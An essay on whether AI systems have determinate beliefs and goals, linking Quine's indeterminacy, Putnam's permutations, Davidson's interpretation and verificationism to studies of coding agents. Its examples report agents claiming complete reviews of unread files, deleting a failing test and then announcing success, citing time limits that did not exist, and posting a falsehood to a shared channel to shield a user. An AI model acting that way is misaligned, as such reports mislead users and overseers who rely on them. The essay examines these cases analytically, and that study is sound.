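# Whether AI systems have determinate beliefs and goals, given only their behaviour and internal activations

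## Beliefs, goals and the evidence available about an AI system

People often explain the behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) system by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. They say that a chess program wants to win, or that a chatbot believes that Paris is the capital of France or that somebody is testing it. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, and they have long disputed what makes it true that a person, an animal or a machine has one attitude rather than another. For an AI system, the evidence consists of its behaviour and the numbers it computes internally, which are far easier to inspect than the states of a brain. It is an open question whether that evidence settles what the system believes and wants and, where it does not, whether there is any further fact about what the system believes and wants.

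Coding agents often overstate what they have done, which illustrates the difficulty. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop to open files, execute commands and edit code, and writes a report when it stops. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service before its release. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. It claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, and did not mention the gap in a further 27.5%. Smyth and colleagues counted mismatches between each report and the log of the agent's actions, and made no judgement about intent.

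Suppose an agent writes "I reviewed all the files" after skipping four of them. It may have believed what it wrote. It may have known the statement was false and meant to mislead the user. Or it may have learned in training to end long tasks with that phrase, and produced it without any belief or intention. The log is consistent with all three explanations, but they lead to different expectations about what the agent will do next.

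An agent that is honestly mistaken should act on its belief as well as state it. It will treat the skipped files as checked in later work, repeat the claim when asked, and withdraw it on seeing the log. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session that looks like this. An agent repairing a database said its change ensured that the missing tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after that, and found that the routine discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

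A deceptive agent makes a false statement because of the effect it expects on the reader. Its report should therefore change with the audience and the chance of getting caught, and it may be candid with anyone it has no reason to mislead. *Trilemma* (2026) gives an example from an experiment in which agents represented employees. Alice's agent posted a false statement about her experience to a shared channel and acknowledged that it was false. The agent considered a public correction but decided against it because the falsehood protected Alice, though it was entirely open with her.

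If the phrase is instead a habit, it should follow its cue, such as the end of a long task or the format of a summary, whoever is reading. A direct question is a different cue and may bring out a different answer. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that when he asked agents that had claimed to be finished whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. He suspects that this behaviour comes from a jumble of learned heuristics rather than deliberate sabotage, though he adds that the model may have known "at some level" that the work was incomplete.

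In many real transcripts, it is harder to tell mistake, habit and deception apart. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reproduces a session in which an agent had to convert a set of software tests. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed one failing test, then told the user, with a green tick, that the tests were converted. A simple mistake is unlikely, since the agent had just noted the deletion. But its visible reasoning contains nothing about what the user would come to think, so habit and deception both remain possible.

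Questioning an agent afterwards gives only limited evidence of its earlier beliefs and goals. According to *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), agents could supply 93.6% of the facts about the state of a task when questioned, while their own reports supported only 52.0%. Ignorance cannot explain most of that gap, but information that an agent can retrieve on request may have played no part in writing the report. Confessions are also unreliable evidence of an agent's earlier state of mind, because an agent may confess to lies it did not tell. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) treats the false claims that an agent later acknowledges as a lower bound on deliberate deception. In 2,768 transcripts, however, agents acknowledged falsehoods where the checkers had flagged none, and a second check found a verifiable falsehood in only 795 of them.

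### Propositional attitudes

A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, wanting or intending that something is the case. Its content is the condition under which the belief is true or the goal is met. Chalmers (2025) sets out the usual scheme in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the review is complete. One agent may believe this, another may want it to be true, and another may suppose it to work out what would follow. Some attitudes come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a utility expresses how strongly the subject prefers one outcome to another.

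Belief and desire explain behaviour only in combination. In Chalmers's version of the principle that links them, a system desires something roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, present belief, desire and action as a triangle in which anyone who knows two can make a fair guess at the third.

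With only the action to go on, one can trade belief against desire. Let *c* be an agent's credence that its work is complete, *G* the value it places on truthfully reporting completion, and *L* the cost it attaches to reporting completion falsely. If it weighs expected gain against expected loss, it will report completion whenever

*cG* > (1 − *c*)*L*.

An agent that is confident the work is complete (*c* = 0.9) and cares a great deal about accuracy (*L* = 5*G*) reports completion, because its expected gain of 0.9*G* is more than its expected loss of 0.5*G*. An agent that doubts the work is complete (*c* = 0.2) and hardly minds being wrong (*L* = 0.1*G*) writes the same sentence, because 0.2*G* is more than 0.08*G*.

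Inferring beliefs from behaviour is easier with animals than with language models because animals' goals are seldom in much doubt. Smith and colleagues point out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, so an observer can assume the goal and infer the belief. Nobody has a comparable list for language models. Naming the reduction of training error as a model's goal, though an obvious choice, is like saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness, which animals don't think about.

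Assessing an AI system's safety requires knowing its beliefs and goals, and a list of the concepts active inside it does not supply them. In Chalmers's example, a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the complete proposition is not enough, because a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal. This limits what some tools for studying internal states can show. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic decomposed the internal states of one of its models, Claude 3 Sonnet, into millions of features, one of which responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Such a feature shows that the model represents the bridge in some way, but not what, if anything, the model believes about it.

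None of this assumes that the system is conscious. Chalmers proposes a broader category of generalised propositional attitudes, which includes a thermostat's representing the temperature as 60 degrees and aiming for 70. Someone who denies that machines have minds can replace "belief" and "desire" with "model" and "goal", but must still say which model and goal a given system has.

### What an investigator can measure

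A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes the input tokens through a series of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Stored numbers called weights determine how each layer transforms the activations it receives. Developers set the weights through training and do not enter beliefs or goals at any stage. They first adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, then adjust them further so that it more often produces outputs that human raters or automatic checks score highly.

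Chalmers uses this architecture to locate two kinds of attitude. Dispositional attitudes, which a subject has even when they are idle, would lie in the weights, and occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, would lie in the activations. A sleeping person, for example, still believes that Paris is the capital of France but is not actively judging that it is. The distinction is relevant to the agent that reports "done" and admits otherwise when asked. The truth may have been available to the agent from its weights and the earlier text, but not active while it wrote its report.

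Researchers rely largely on two tools to connect activations with content. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property off the activations. In an intervention, a researcher changes the activations to see how the output changes. Chalmers illustrates both with a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 to play the board game Othello. Using probes, the researchers could tell from the activations whether, for instance, there was a black tile on square e4. That alone is weak evidence, since activations may correlate with many things that the network never uses. But when the researchers changed the pattern for a black tile into the pattern for a white one, the network's moves suited a white tile, so the pattern affected its moves as a belief about the board would.

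The developer of a model can record all its weights, every activation on any chosen input, and its training history. Nobody has such a record for any human being. The developer can also put the model into as many invented situations as time allows, rerun each one from the same starting point, and change a single word to see what difference it makes. Chalmers notes that no general method can calculate certain facts about what a program will eventually do, and no one can run every possible input. Even so, lack of access is a much smaller obstacle here than in psychology.

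The record contains no agreed labels for attitudes such as belief and desire. In Othello, the rules and the list of moves determine whether there is a black tile on e4, so a researcher can train a probe on correct answers and count its errors. Researchers can also confirm from the log that the agent skipped four files, but they cannot determine from it whether the agent believed it had opened them. Smith and colleagues argue that this shortage of trustworthy examples is the main obstacle to research on detecting deceptive intent, and the same shortage affects belief and desire more widely.

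It is difficult to create a case in which a model's belief is known in advance. One technique tries to make a model believe a false statement by training it on many invented documents that treat the statement as fact. But to check whether the training worked, researchers have to use the same methods that they would use on any other belief. Agents' own admissions have a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues based their classification of misleading reports on cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded the point. The concession is good evidence that the claim was false or unsupported, but much weaker evidence of what the agent believed when it made the claim.

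### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Evidence can fit several attributions of beliefs and goals because of either underdetermination or indeterminacy. In cases of underdetermination, one of the attributions may still be true, but the investigator has not found out which, and more evidence might settle the question. In cases of indeterminacy, several attributions fit all the facts, including those nobody has collected, so nothing makes one of them the true one and more evidence cannot settle the question.

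Smyth and colleagues give a good example of underdetermination in discussing why agents overclaim. Suppose that every task in training is easy enough that the model always does the work it reports. A model with the goal of completing tasks and a model with the goal of claiming to have completed them would then behave identically and receive identical rewards. The two models would behave differently only when the work became hard and claiming to have done it stayed easy, which may first happen after release. Smyth and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation of overclaiming and did not test it, but the example illustrates underdetermination even if the explanation is wrong.

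Smith and colleagues illustrate indeterminacy with a person who arrives at the office without a keycard and says that it is at home. Many propositions could describe what this person believes, such as that the card is on the bed, in the bedroom, on some flat surface or in a coat pocket. Smith and colleagues doubt that there is any deeper truth about which proposition is the right one. If someone asks "on the bed?", the person may think about it and form a view, but that would be a new belief rather than a report of the old one.

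This indeterminacy is mild, because the belief's general content is clear and only how finely to state it is unsettled. The person certainly does not believe that the card is in the office, and will borrow a visitor's pass whichever description one prefers. Something similar may hold of an agent that believes it has "reviewed" a set of files. In 17.8% of the runs in which Smyth and colleagues' agents touched every file, they viewed less than half of the lines. There may be no precise answer to whether such an agent takes "reviewed" to mean opened, read or examined. "Finished" is just as imprecise. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes an experiment in which the share of false completion reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers removed a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The task was no more complete than before, but some of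 those agents may have meant that their own part was over.

People who rely on a system most need to know whether the competing attributions ever predict different behaviour. If they predict the same behaviour in every situation, as the finer descriptions of the keycard belief very nearly do, choosing the wrong one does not impair prediction or control. But the goals "complete tasks" and "claim to complete tasks" may predict the same behaviour on ten thousand easy jobs and different behaviour on the first hard one. Smith and colleagues speak of attributions that give identical predictions "in the situations we care about", which is a weaker condition than agreement everywhere. Those situations change when a system gets new tools or longer tasks, so an ambiguity that was harmless in last year's tests can become dangerous without any change in the model.

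Two attributions of beliefs and goals can fit the available evidence equally well but disagree about what a model will do on a hard task. This kind of tie is dangerous, but it can at least be investigated. Once training has fixed the weights, the model's next-token probabilities are settled for every input, including untried ones, so there is already a fact about which prediction is better.

That fact may still not determine what the goal is. When an agent stops early on a hard task and reports success, an interpreter can conclude that it only wanted to appear to complete tasks. But the interpreter can also keep the original goal and revise the belief, by supposing that the agent wanted to finish but thought its time had run out. Greenblatt has seen agents cite time limits that did not exist, and found it hard to tell whether they believed these excuses.

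## The classical arguments that evidence leaves content open

Philosophers of language studied a version of the trade-off between an agent's beliefs and its goals long before language models existed. They asked what fixes the meaning of a speaker's words, given everything the speaker says and does, and several concluded that nothing fixes it completely. Their arguments extend to beliefs, because people usually learn what others believe from what they say.

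### Radical translation

The American philosopher Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagined a linguist translating, without an interpreter, a language unrelated to any the linguist knows. The linguist can observe only the speakers' behaviour and surroundings. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Look, a rabbit", as a first guess.

To test the guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes whether the speaker agrees. The linguist must first work out which of the usual replies, say "Evet" and "Yok", means yes and which means no. The linguist repeats the speakers' own remarks back to them and takes the more common reply as yes, since people tend to agree with what they have just said. The linguist can then find out which situations prompt a yes to "Gavagai?" and which prompt a no. Quine calls these two classes of sensory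 stimulation together the stimulus meaning of the sentence. If "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning, the linguist has ordinary inductive evidence for translating one sentence as the other.

That evidence does not settle what the word "gavagai" applies to. Whenever a rabbit is in view, an undetached part of it, such as an ear, and a brief stage of its life are also in view. Someone who used "gavagai" for undetached rabbit parts would say yes and no on the same occasions as someone who used it for rabbits. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it.

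The linguist might point to a rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes suggests that a gavagai is a whole rabbit only if the linguist has correctly identified the local expression for "is the same as". If that expression instead means "is part of the same animal as", a speaker who is talking about rabbit parts will also say yes. Quine calls the linguist's guesses about words and grammatical devices analytical hypotheses. He argues that a linguist can make up for a change in one of them by changing others, so that the whole set still fits everything the speakers are disposed to say.

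The result is the inscrutability of reference, the thesis that nothing settles which objects a word applies to. It does not affect the truth of whole sentences, since "there is a rabbit here" and "there is an undetached rabbit part here" are true in the same situations. Quine also defended a stronger thesis about whole sentences, the indeterminacy of translation. He held that two complete translation manuals could fit all the speakers' dispositions and still translate the same sentence in ways that are not even loosely equivalent, so that one translation might be true and the other false.

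Quine expected translations to diverge most for sentences remote from observation, such as "Neutrinos lack mass", and least for sentences that depend directly on what people can perceive. By that standard, the meaning of a coding agent's statement that a test failed is fairly well fixed, but the meaning of its statement that it cares about honesty is much less so.

### Swapping what the words refer to

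The American philosopher Hilary Putnam published a more general argument about reference in 1981. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* illustrates the argument with a permutation of the objects in the world that can make the word "cat" apply to cherries. A permutation sends each object to exactly one object and leaves none out.

Suppose, for example, that a coding agent is working on files 1, 2 and 3, which it calls "main", "tests" and "notes". It has opened files 1 and 2, and file 2 imports code from file 1. We can then map file 1 to file 2, file 2 to file 3, and file 3 to file 1, and adjust the predicates to match.

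| Expression | Ordinary scheme | Rival scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "main" refers to | file 1 | file 2 |
| "tests" refers to | file 2 | file 3 |
| "notes" refers to | file 3 | file 1 |
| "was opened" applies to | files 1 and 2 | files 2 and 3 |
| "imports" relates | file 2 to file 1 | file 3 to file 2 |

"Main was opened" is true on both schemes, because "main" refers to file 1 on the ordinary scheme and file 2 on the rival one, and "was opened" applies to that file in each case. "Tests imports main" is also true on both, and "Notes was opened" is false on both. "Every file was opened" is false on both too, because there is one file that "was opened" does not apply to, which is file 3 on the ordinary scheme and file 1 on the rival one.

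Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, gives a general recipe. Let *f* be any permutation of the objects. If a name ordinarily refers to *n*, let it refer to *f*(*n*) instead. If a predicate ordinarily applies to *x*, let it apply to *f*(*x*). Since *f* never sends two objects to the same object, *f*(*n*) falls under the new predicate exactly when *n* fell under the old one. Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value. Compounds built with "not" and "and" keep theirs because their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. Sentences with "every" and "some" also keep theirs, because *f* leaves no object out.

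The two schemes agree whichever files the agent has opened. On the rival scheme, "was opened" applies to a file when the agent opened the file one step before it in the cycle. "Main was opened" is therefore true exactly when the agent opened the file before file 2, which is file 1, so both schemes give the sentence the same truth condition. Williams notes an exception when one of the swapped objects does not exist, but adds that a permutation onto things that exist in every situation, such as numbers, would avoid it.

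Putnam's argument therefore leaves much less of a belief's content open than it first appears to. If content is the condition under which the belief is true, the agent believes the same thing about its progress on either scheme. Only the way the parts of the belief connect to objects remains open. Putnam used the argument against metaphysical realism, roughly the view that words correspond to a mind-independent world in a single correct way. He did not accept that reference is radically indeterminate.

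### Solving for belief and meaning together

Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out the conditions under which a speaker's sentences are true. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes his starting point. The interpreter can tell which sentences the speaker holds true and when, for example that she holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. The speaker holds that sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes about the weather. Someone who knew either the meaning or the belief could infer the other, but the interpreter starts out knowing neither.

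Davidson's interpreter starts from the principle of charity, the rule that an interpretation should make the speaker largely right and reasonable. The interpreter assumes that a speaker in the rain believes it is raining, takes "Es regnet" to mean that it is raining, and then checks this against other occasions and other sentences containing the same words. Quine had used a milder version of the rule, advising translators that a startlingly false statement is more likely to reflect a bad translation than a foolish speaker. Davidson put intelligibility first, so his interpreter may attribute a false belief when that makes better sense of what the speaker does.

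Charity rules out many interpretations but leaves more than one. In Davidson's example, someone regularly calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can take her to mean green by "blue" and to believe, correctly, that emeralds are green. Or the interpreter can take her to mean blue and to believe, wrongly, that emeralds are blue. Davidson thought that no fact about the world decides between these interpretations. Unlike in Putnam's argument, the choice affects whether whole sentences are true, because "that emerald is blue" is true on the first interpretation and false on the second.

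The same trade-off arises when a coding agent opens every file, views fewer than half of the lines and writes that it "reviewed" the files. By "reviewed" it may mean "opened", in which case its belief is true, or "read in full", in which case its belief is false. An investigator can ask whether it read every line, but must then interpret the word "read" in its answer. Further questions make the odd interpretations more cumbersome, but on Davidson's view they do not necessarily eliminate all of them.

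*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that the correct interpretation of any use of an expression depends on the speaker's intentions and other attitudes, and that without them the expression would have no standing meaning. If that is right, English convention alone would not settle what "reviewed" means when an agent uses it. Nor could an investigator first establish what a model's words mean and then infer its beliefs from them, because the meanings depend partly on the model's attitudes.

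Davidson was not alarmed by this, and compared rival schemes of interpretation to temperature scales. The readings 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit do not conflict, because they give the same temperature and a formula (*F* = 1.8*C* + 32) converts one into the other. Similarly, one interpreter might take "Rome" to refer to Rome, and another to an area 100 miles south of it. If the second also takes "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, the two will agree about which sentences are true.

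The comparison suits the Rome example because a permutation works as a conversion formula. It also suggests how to tell facts from artefacts of a scheme. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but the same rise in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68. The second temperature is hotter on both scales, but "twice as hot" only in Celsius. In the emerald example, both interpreters agree about when the speaker says "blue" but disagree about whether she has a false belief. If Davidson is right, the answer depends on the scheme of interpretation, just as "twice as hot" depends on the temperature scale. This would be a problem for people investigating AI, who often want to know whether an agent believed its own false report.

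### The premises and the main objections

The arguments differ in detail, but the case for indeterminacy needs roughly four premises:

1. The only facts that bear on what speakers mean are their dispositions to respond to observable circumstances.
2. At least two schemes of interpretation fit all of those dispositions and still disagree.
3. No further standard, such as simplicity, makes one of the schemes true rather than just convenient.
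4. If all the relevant facts leave a question about meaning open, there is no fact that answers it.

Together they imply that nothing makes any one scheme the true one.

**Quine's first premise is that only behaviour counts.** He argued that people learn language from publicly observable cues, so what the community cannot observe cannot be part of what its words mean. He excluded the brain on principle, writing that "to look deep into the subject's head would be inappropriate even if feasible." He also considered the objection that a bilingual speaker has some neural state that pairs each sentence with its correct translation. He granted that such a state might exist, but replied that a second bilingual could have a different one, pair the sentences incompatibly with the first, and still speak each language exactly as the first does.

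This reply is reasonable as a point about public language but weaker as a point about minds, because its defenders grant that the two bilinguals differ internally and only deny that the difference is one of meaning. Someone who wants to know what a particular bilingual thinks has no obvious reason to ignore that difference.

Another objection does not depend on the brain. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock all argue that Quine's conclusion conflicts with people's authority over their own meanings, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If reference is inscrutable in a foreign language, it is also inscrutable in one's own, so people cannot know whether they are thinking about rabbits or rabbit parts. Many readers take this to mean that one of Quine's premises must be false. This objection is hard to use in defence of determinate meaning in a language model, because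 the model's reports about itself are among the outputs that need interpreting.

**The second premise is that rival schemes exist.** Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, attacked this premise in 1975 by asking how the rival schemes would apply to combinations of words. *Gavagai again* (Williams 2007) reconstructs his argument. If "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts, the scheme also needs a rule for what "white" applies to. If "white" applies to all white things, a brown rabbit with one white foot makes "there is a white rabbit" true, because the foot is both white and an undetached rabbit part. If it applies only to parts of white rabbits, a white house doesn't count as white. If it applies to parts of any white thing, "white house" works, but the brown rabbit again makes "there is a white rabbit" true, because its foot is a white thing whose parts are also undetached rabbit parts.

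The American philosopher Jerry Fodor added a similar case. A rabbit's ear is both an ear and an undetached rabbit part, so the rival scheme makes the sentence "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" true, which no ordinary speaker would accept. These cases show that a rival scheme that seems to work for one-word sentences can fail once speakers combine words. Williams responded by constructing detailed rival schemes for a fragment of English that includes tense and talk of possibility, but he did not believe anyone could prove them equivalent to the ordinary scheme on every sentence, although one can prove this for permutations.

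Evans's objection does not affect permutations, because they reinterpret "white" and "rabbit" together, so "white rabbit" is true in exactly the same situations as before. For permutations, premise 2 is a theorem, but the theorem shows only that reference can vary while truth conditions stay almost the same. The stronger thesis, that whole sentences could have incompatible translations, has no comparable proof. Quine admitted that a real example would be hard to give, because someone would have to translate an entire language a second time from scratch, but he thought that reflection on the available data made the thesis plausible anyway. Davidson's emeralds are a small example, but they involve one word and one mistake, not two complete and incompatible accounts of what someone thinks.

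The **third premise** is that no further standard settles the content. Simplicity is the obvious candidate for such a standard, and Evans gave it an important role. The rule that "main" refers to file 1 is simpler than a rule that shifts its reference one place around a cycle.

In *Davidson on reference*, however, Williams imagines an interpreter who coins a new name for each swapped object and a new predicate for each adjusted predicate. In that vocabulary, the rival scheme is exactly as short as the ordinary one, so which scheme is simpler depends on the choice of language. David Lewis proposed privileging a language whose basic words stand for fundamental properties, but that requires a substantial view about which properties are fundamental.

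A causal standard is more promising. Williams observes that permutations allow "Aristotle" to refer to a small furry creature on Alpha Centauri, with which no speaker has had any contact. Anyone who thinks a name must have some causal connection to its bearer will reject that scheme. Putnam replied that a permutation can also change what "cause" refers to. His critics answered that the connection itself has to hold, whatever anyone calls it. A causal standard does little against Quine's rivals, since rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages are in the same place and affect the speaker together. Evans's objection works best against rabbit parts, and the causal one against distant objects. Someone who accepts both can dismiss most of the famous examples, but that does not prove that only one scheme is left.

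The linguist Noam Chomsky objected to premise 4, that there is no further fact. He argued that Quine had found only the ordinary underdetermination of theory by data. Any set of observations fits more than one physical theory, but nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Chomsky saw no reason to treat linguistics differently.

Quine answered that translation remains open even after one has settled on a theory of nature. Two translators could accept the same physics, down to the last particle, while one attributes that physics to the speaker and the other attributes a strange alternative that predicts the same observations. Quine claimed that nothing in their shared physics could show either to be wrong. In physics, one can adopt a theory and treat the facts as whatever it describes, but the translators have already done so and still disagree.

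This answer depends on premise 1. A complete physics would describe the speaker's brain as well as the speaker's behaviour, so Quine needs a reason to think that facts about the brain could not favour one translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection from Robert Kirk. He argues that indeterminacy follows only if matching stimulus meanings exhausts the facts about translation, in which case the comparison with physics adds nothing. According to *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014), Quine would reply that a claim about what someone's word refers to is only a claim that a certain pairing of words fits observable behaviour. This reply relies on his wider view that the meaning of a statement lies in its evidence, and those who reject that view can side with Chomsky.

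### When every activation is readable

Premise 1 is false when the question is what a neural network believes. Quine excluded what happens inside the head because he was studying a public language, but a developer who wants to know whether an agent is lying has no such reason to ignore its internals. *Concept Alignment* (2024) uses Quine's own argument to reach a similar position. It argues that people and models such as ChatGPT understand each other through a shared conceptual structure, and that competent use of language is not enough to establish one.

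Activations could help show what the agent that "reviewed" its files means by that word. Suppose researchers find one internal pattern that tracks which files the agent has opened and another that tracks how much of each file it has read. If changing the first pattern affects whether the agent writes "reviewed" and changing the second does not, that is some evidence that the agent uses the word to mean "opened". Two agents could write identical reports and still differ in this respect, much as Quine's two bilinguals differ in their nerves. The result would not be conclusive, since someone would still have to say which patterns count as beliefs, but it would help in choosing between interpretations that behaviour alone leaves open.

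A defender of indeterminacy can restate premise 1 to include activations and the results of interventions. Premise 2 must then hold for this larger body of evidence, and for permutations it does. In the network that plays Othello, researchers labelled one pattern as a black tile on square e4. Someone could move every such label to a different square and adjust the meanings of "black", "next to" and "legal move" to match. The relabelled account would predict the effect of each intervention equally well. More measurements inside the network would not rule it out, because a permutation changes only how the internal patterns connect to things outside the network.

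Facts about those connections might help. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) argues that a model's words can refer to things because the text it learned from has the right history, even if the model has no access to that history. For example, the people who wrote about Paris had dealings with the city, directly or through others, and the model's use of the word descends from theirs. This history is evidence beyond outputs and activations. An investigator who has only those two cannot rule out the permuted schemes, although they rarely affect whether a belief is true or what the system will do.

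It is an open question whether premise 2 is true of whole beliefs once activations count as evidence. Nobody has produced two complete accounts of a network that fit all its behaviour and internal workings but attribute incompatible beliefs to it throughout. Quine did not produce such a pair for a human speaker, even with only behaviour to fit, and each new kind of measurement adds evidence that rival accounts must fit. But no theorem guarantees that only one account will fit all the evidence.

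Premise 3 is still plausible where it concerns simplicity, because researchers choose the vocabulary in which they describe a network, and an account that is short in one vocabulary may be long in another. Premise 4 is, if anything, easier to accept for a network than for a person. It is hard to see what could make an attribution true beyond the network's weights, activations, training history and surroundings. But the premise applies only when all of those facts leave the question open. An investigator who has read some transcripts and trained a few probes knows only a small fraction of those facts, so Chomsky's diagnosis of ordinary underdetermination fits most actual disputes about what a model believes.

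## Verificationism: whether an attribution says more than its evidence

Chomsky held that there can be a fact about what a speaker means even when the evidence does not reveal it. Verificationists reject this because they think a claim has no meaning beyond the evidence that could count for or against it. On their view, if two attributions both fit all possible evidence, there is nothing to disagree about.

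### The verification principle and the mind

The logical positivists, whose movement began in Vienna in the 1920s, expressed this view as the verification principle. According to this principle, a statement is meaningful only if it is true or false by definition or if some possible observation would count for or against it. A claim about mountains on the far side of the Moon was therefore meaningful before any spacecraft went there, because people knew what kind of observation would settle it. The positivists considered claims about a reality beyond all experience meaningless, because no observation could count for or against them.

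When the positivists applied the principle to minds, the result was logical behaviourism. Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, traces the idea to arithmetic. Russell and Whitehead had identified each number with a set (two was the set of all two-membered sets), so that talk about numbers became talk about sets. The behaviourists hoped to construct mental events out of actual and possible behaviour in the same way. "She is in pain" would then be shorthand for a long statement about wincing, groaning and what she would do in various circumstances. Nobody ever carried out this reduction in detail, as logicians had for arithmetic, and by the 1960s many sympathisers had retreated to the weaker claim that the meanings of mental words guarantee some links with behaviour, such as that people in pain normally wince.

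### Two verdicts on a tie

If two attributions fit all possible evidence, a verificationist can conclude either that they mean the same thing, and so are true or false together, or that there is no fact about which one is true. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, draws both kinds of conclusion about consciousness. He compares his position to that of Einstein, who took a gravitational field and an accelerating frame of reference to be equivalent because local observation cannot distinguish them. He also writes that there may be "no fact of the matter" about exactly which events in a brain are conscious.

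On one account, the agent that skipped four files and reported a full review believed its report, and on a rival account it did not. These accounts contradict each other unless they use "believe" in different senses. A verificationist who calls them equivalent must therefore compare them as wholes, each with its own use of "believe" and its own matching claims about goals. An investigator could then report that the agent believed what it wrote, as long as she kept to one account throughout. If the question of which account is right is instead empty, she should report neither, and report only what they share, such as their predictions. Only in this second case is the agent's belief indeterminate, because equivalent accounts describe the same fact in two ways.

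### Quine's argument from evidence

Quine thought the positivists were wrong to suppose that each statement has its own evidence, but he kept their link between evidence and meaning. His route from there to the indeterminacy of translation has four steps:

1. The meaning of a statement is a matter of what evidence would count for it, an idea he took from the American philosopher Charles Peirce.
2. Evidence bears on theories only as wholes, as the French physicist Pierre Duhem had argued about physics.
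3. Most single sentences therefore have no separate meaning. The exceptions are sentences that depend directly on observation.
4. A translator has no separate meaning to preserve in the remaining sentences, and can pair them in different ways provided that the whole still fits the evidence.

This is a reconstruction. Grigoriev observes in *Meaning as Hypothesis* that Quine never explored in detail how indeterminacy is connected to the conception of meaning he derived from Peirce and Duhem.

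Step 2 is plausible for beliefs and goals, because a belief predicts a particular report only together with a goal, and an investigator can revise either when the prediction fails. If meaning is a matter of evidence, only the whole package of beliefs and goals has a definite meaning. Both verdicts on a tie then apply. Two packages that fit the same evidence are equivalent as wholes, and the question of which one contains the right sentence about belief is empty.

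A realist can accept step 2 but reject step 1. Duhem's point is about how people test claims, and a claim that people can test only alongside others may still have its own truth condition. Putnam offers a comparison with diseases. When researchers discovered the polio virus, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms had not had polio. Even before that, a doctor could suspect that a patient with every textbook symptom did not have polio, which would have been self-contradictory if "polio" had simply meant the symptoms. Putnam concludes that the name of a disease refers to whatever normally causes the symptoms, and that a cause is not a construction out of its effects.

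If "belief" similarly refers to an inner state that normally produces certain behaviour, two packages of beliefs and goals could fit the same behaviour while only one described the inner state correctly. The realist still has to explain what kind of state that is and why it has one content rather than another. The polio comparison does not help with that, because a virus has no content.

### Turing's test

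In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing dismissed the question "can machines think?" as "too meaningless" to discuss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* recounts. He proposed asking instead whether a machine could do well at an imitation game, in which an interrogator converses at a distance and tries to tell the machine from a human being. Many readers have taken this proposal for behaviourism. It is certainly in the spirit of verificationism, because it replaces a question that has no agreed test with one that does.

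But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test*, Turing regarded doing well in the game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since an intelligent machine might play badly. On that view, "thinks" cannot just mean "passes". He also said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking." His remarks are still compatible with a looser verificationism, on which other evidence could count too.

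Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, tries to reconcile philosophers' general view that the test is hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition for intelligence with the powerful sense that passing it would count for something. Both reactions are reasonable if passing is evidence of thought but not proof of it. Even then, passing would not show which beliefs a machine has, because a machine would pass if it perfectly imitated either a person who makes false statements by mistake or one who makes them to deceive.

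### Dennett's narrower refusal

In *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) reject certain questions about the mind without relying on a general principle of meaning. One case is metacontrast, in which an experimenter briefly shows a disc and then a ring around the same spot, and the subject reports seeing only the ring. The brain may have edited out the disc before it reached consciousness, or the subject may have consciously seen the disc and immediately forgotten it. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that neither the subject's reports nor the timing of events in the brain could decide between these accounts, and that there is no fact about which is right.

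Several commentators called this verificationism. Dennett and Kinsbourne replied that they are realists about conscious experience, but that the question assumes a sharper boundary than the phenomenon has. They compared it to asking exactly when the British Empire learned of the truce in the War of 1812. Officials heard at different times between 24 December 1814 and mid-January 1815. Because the Empire consisted only of its people and institutions, choosing one official's moment as the Empire's would be arbitrary.

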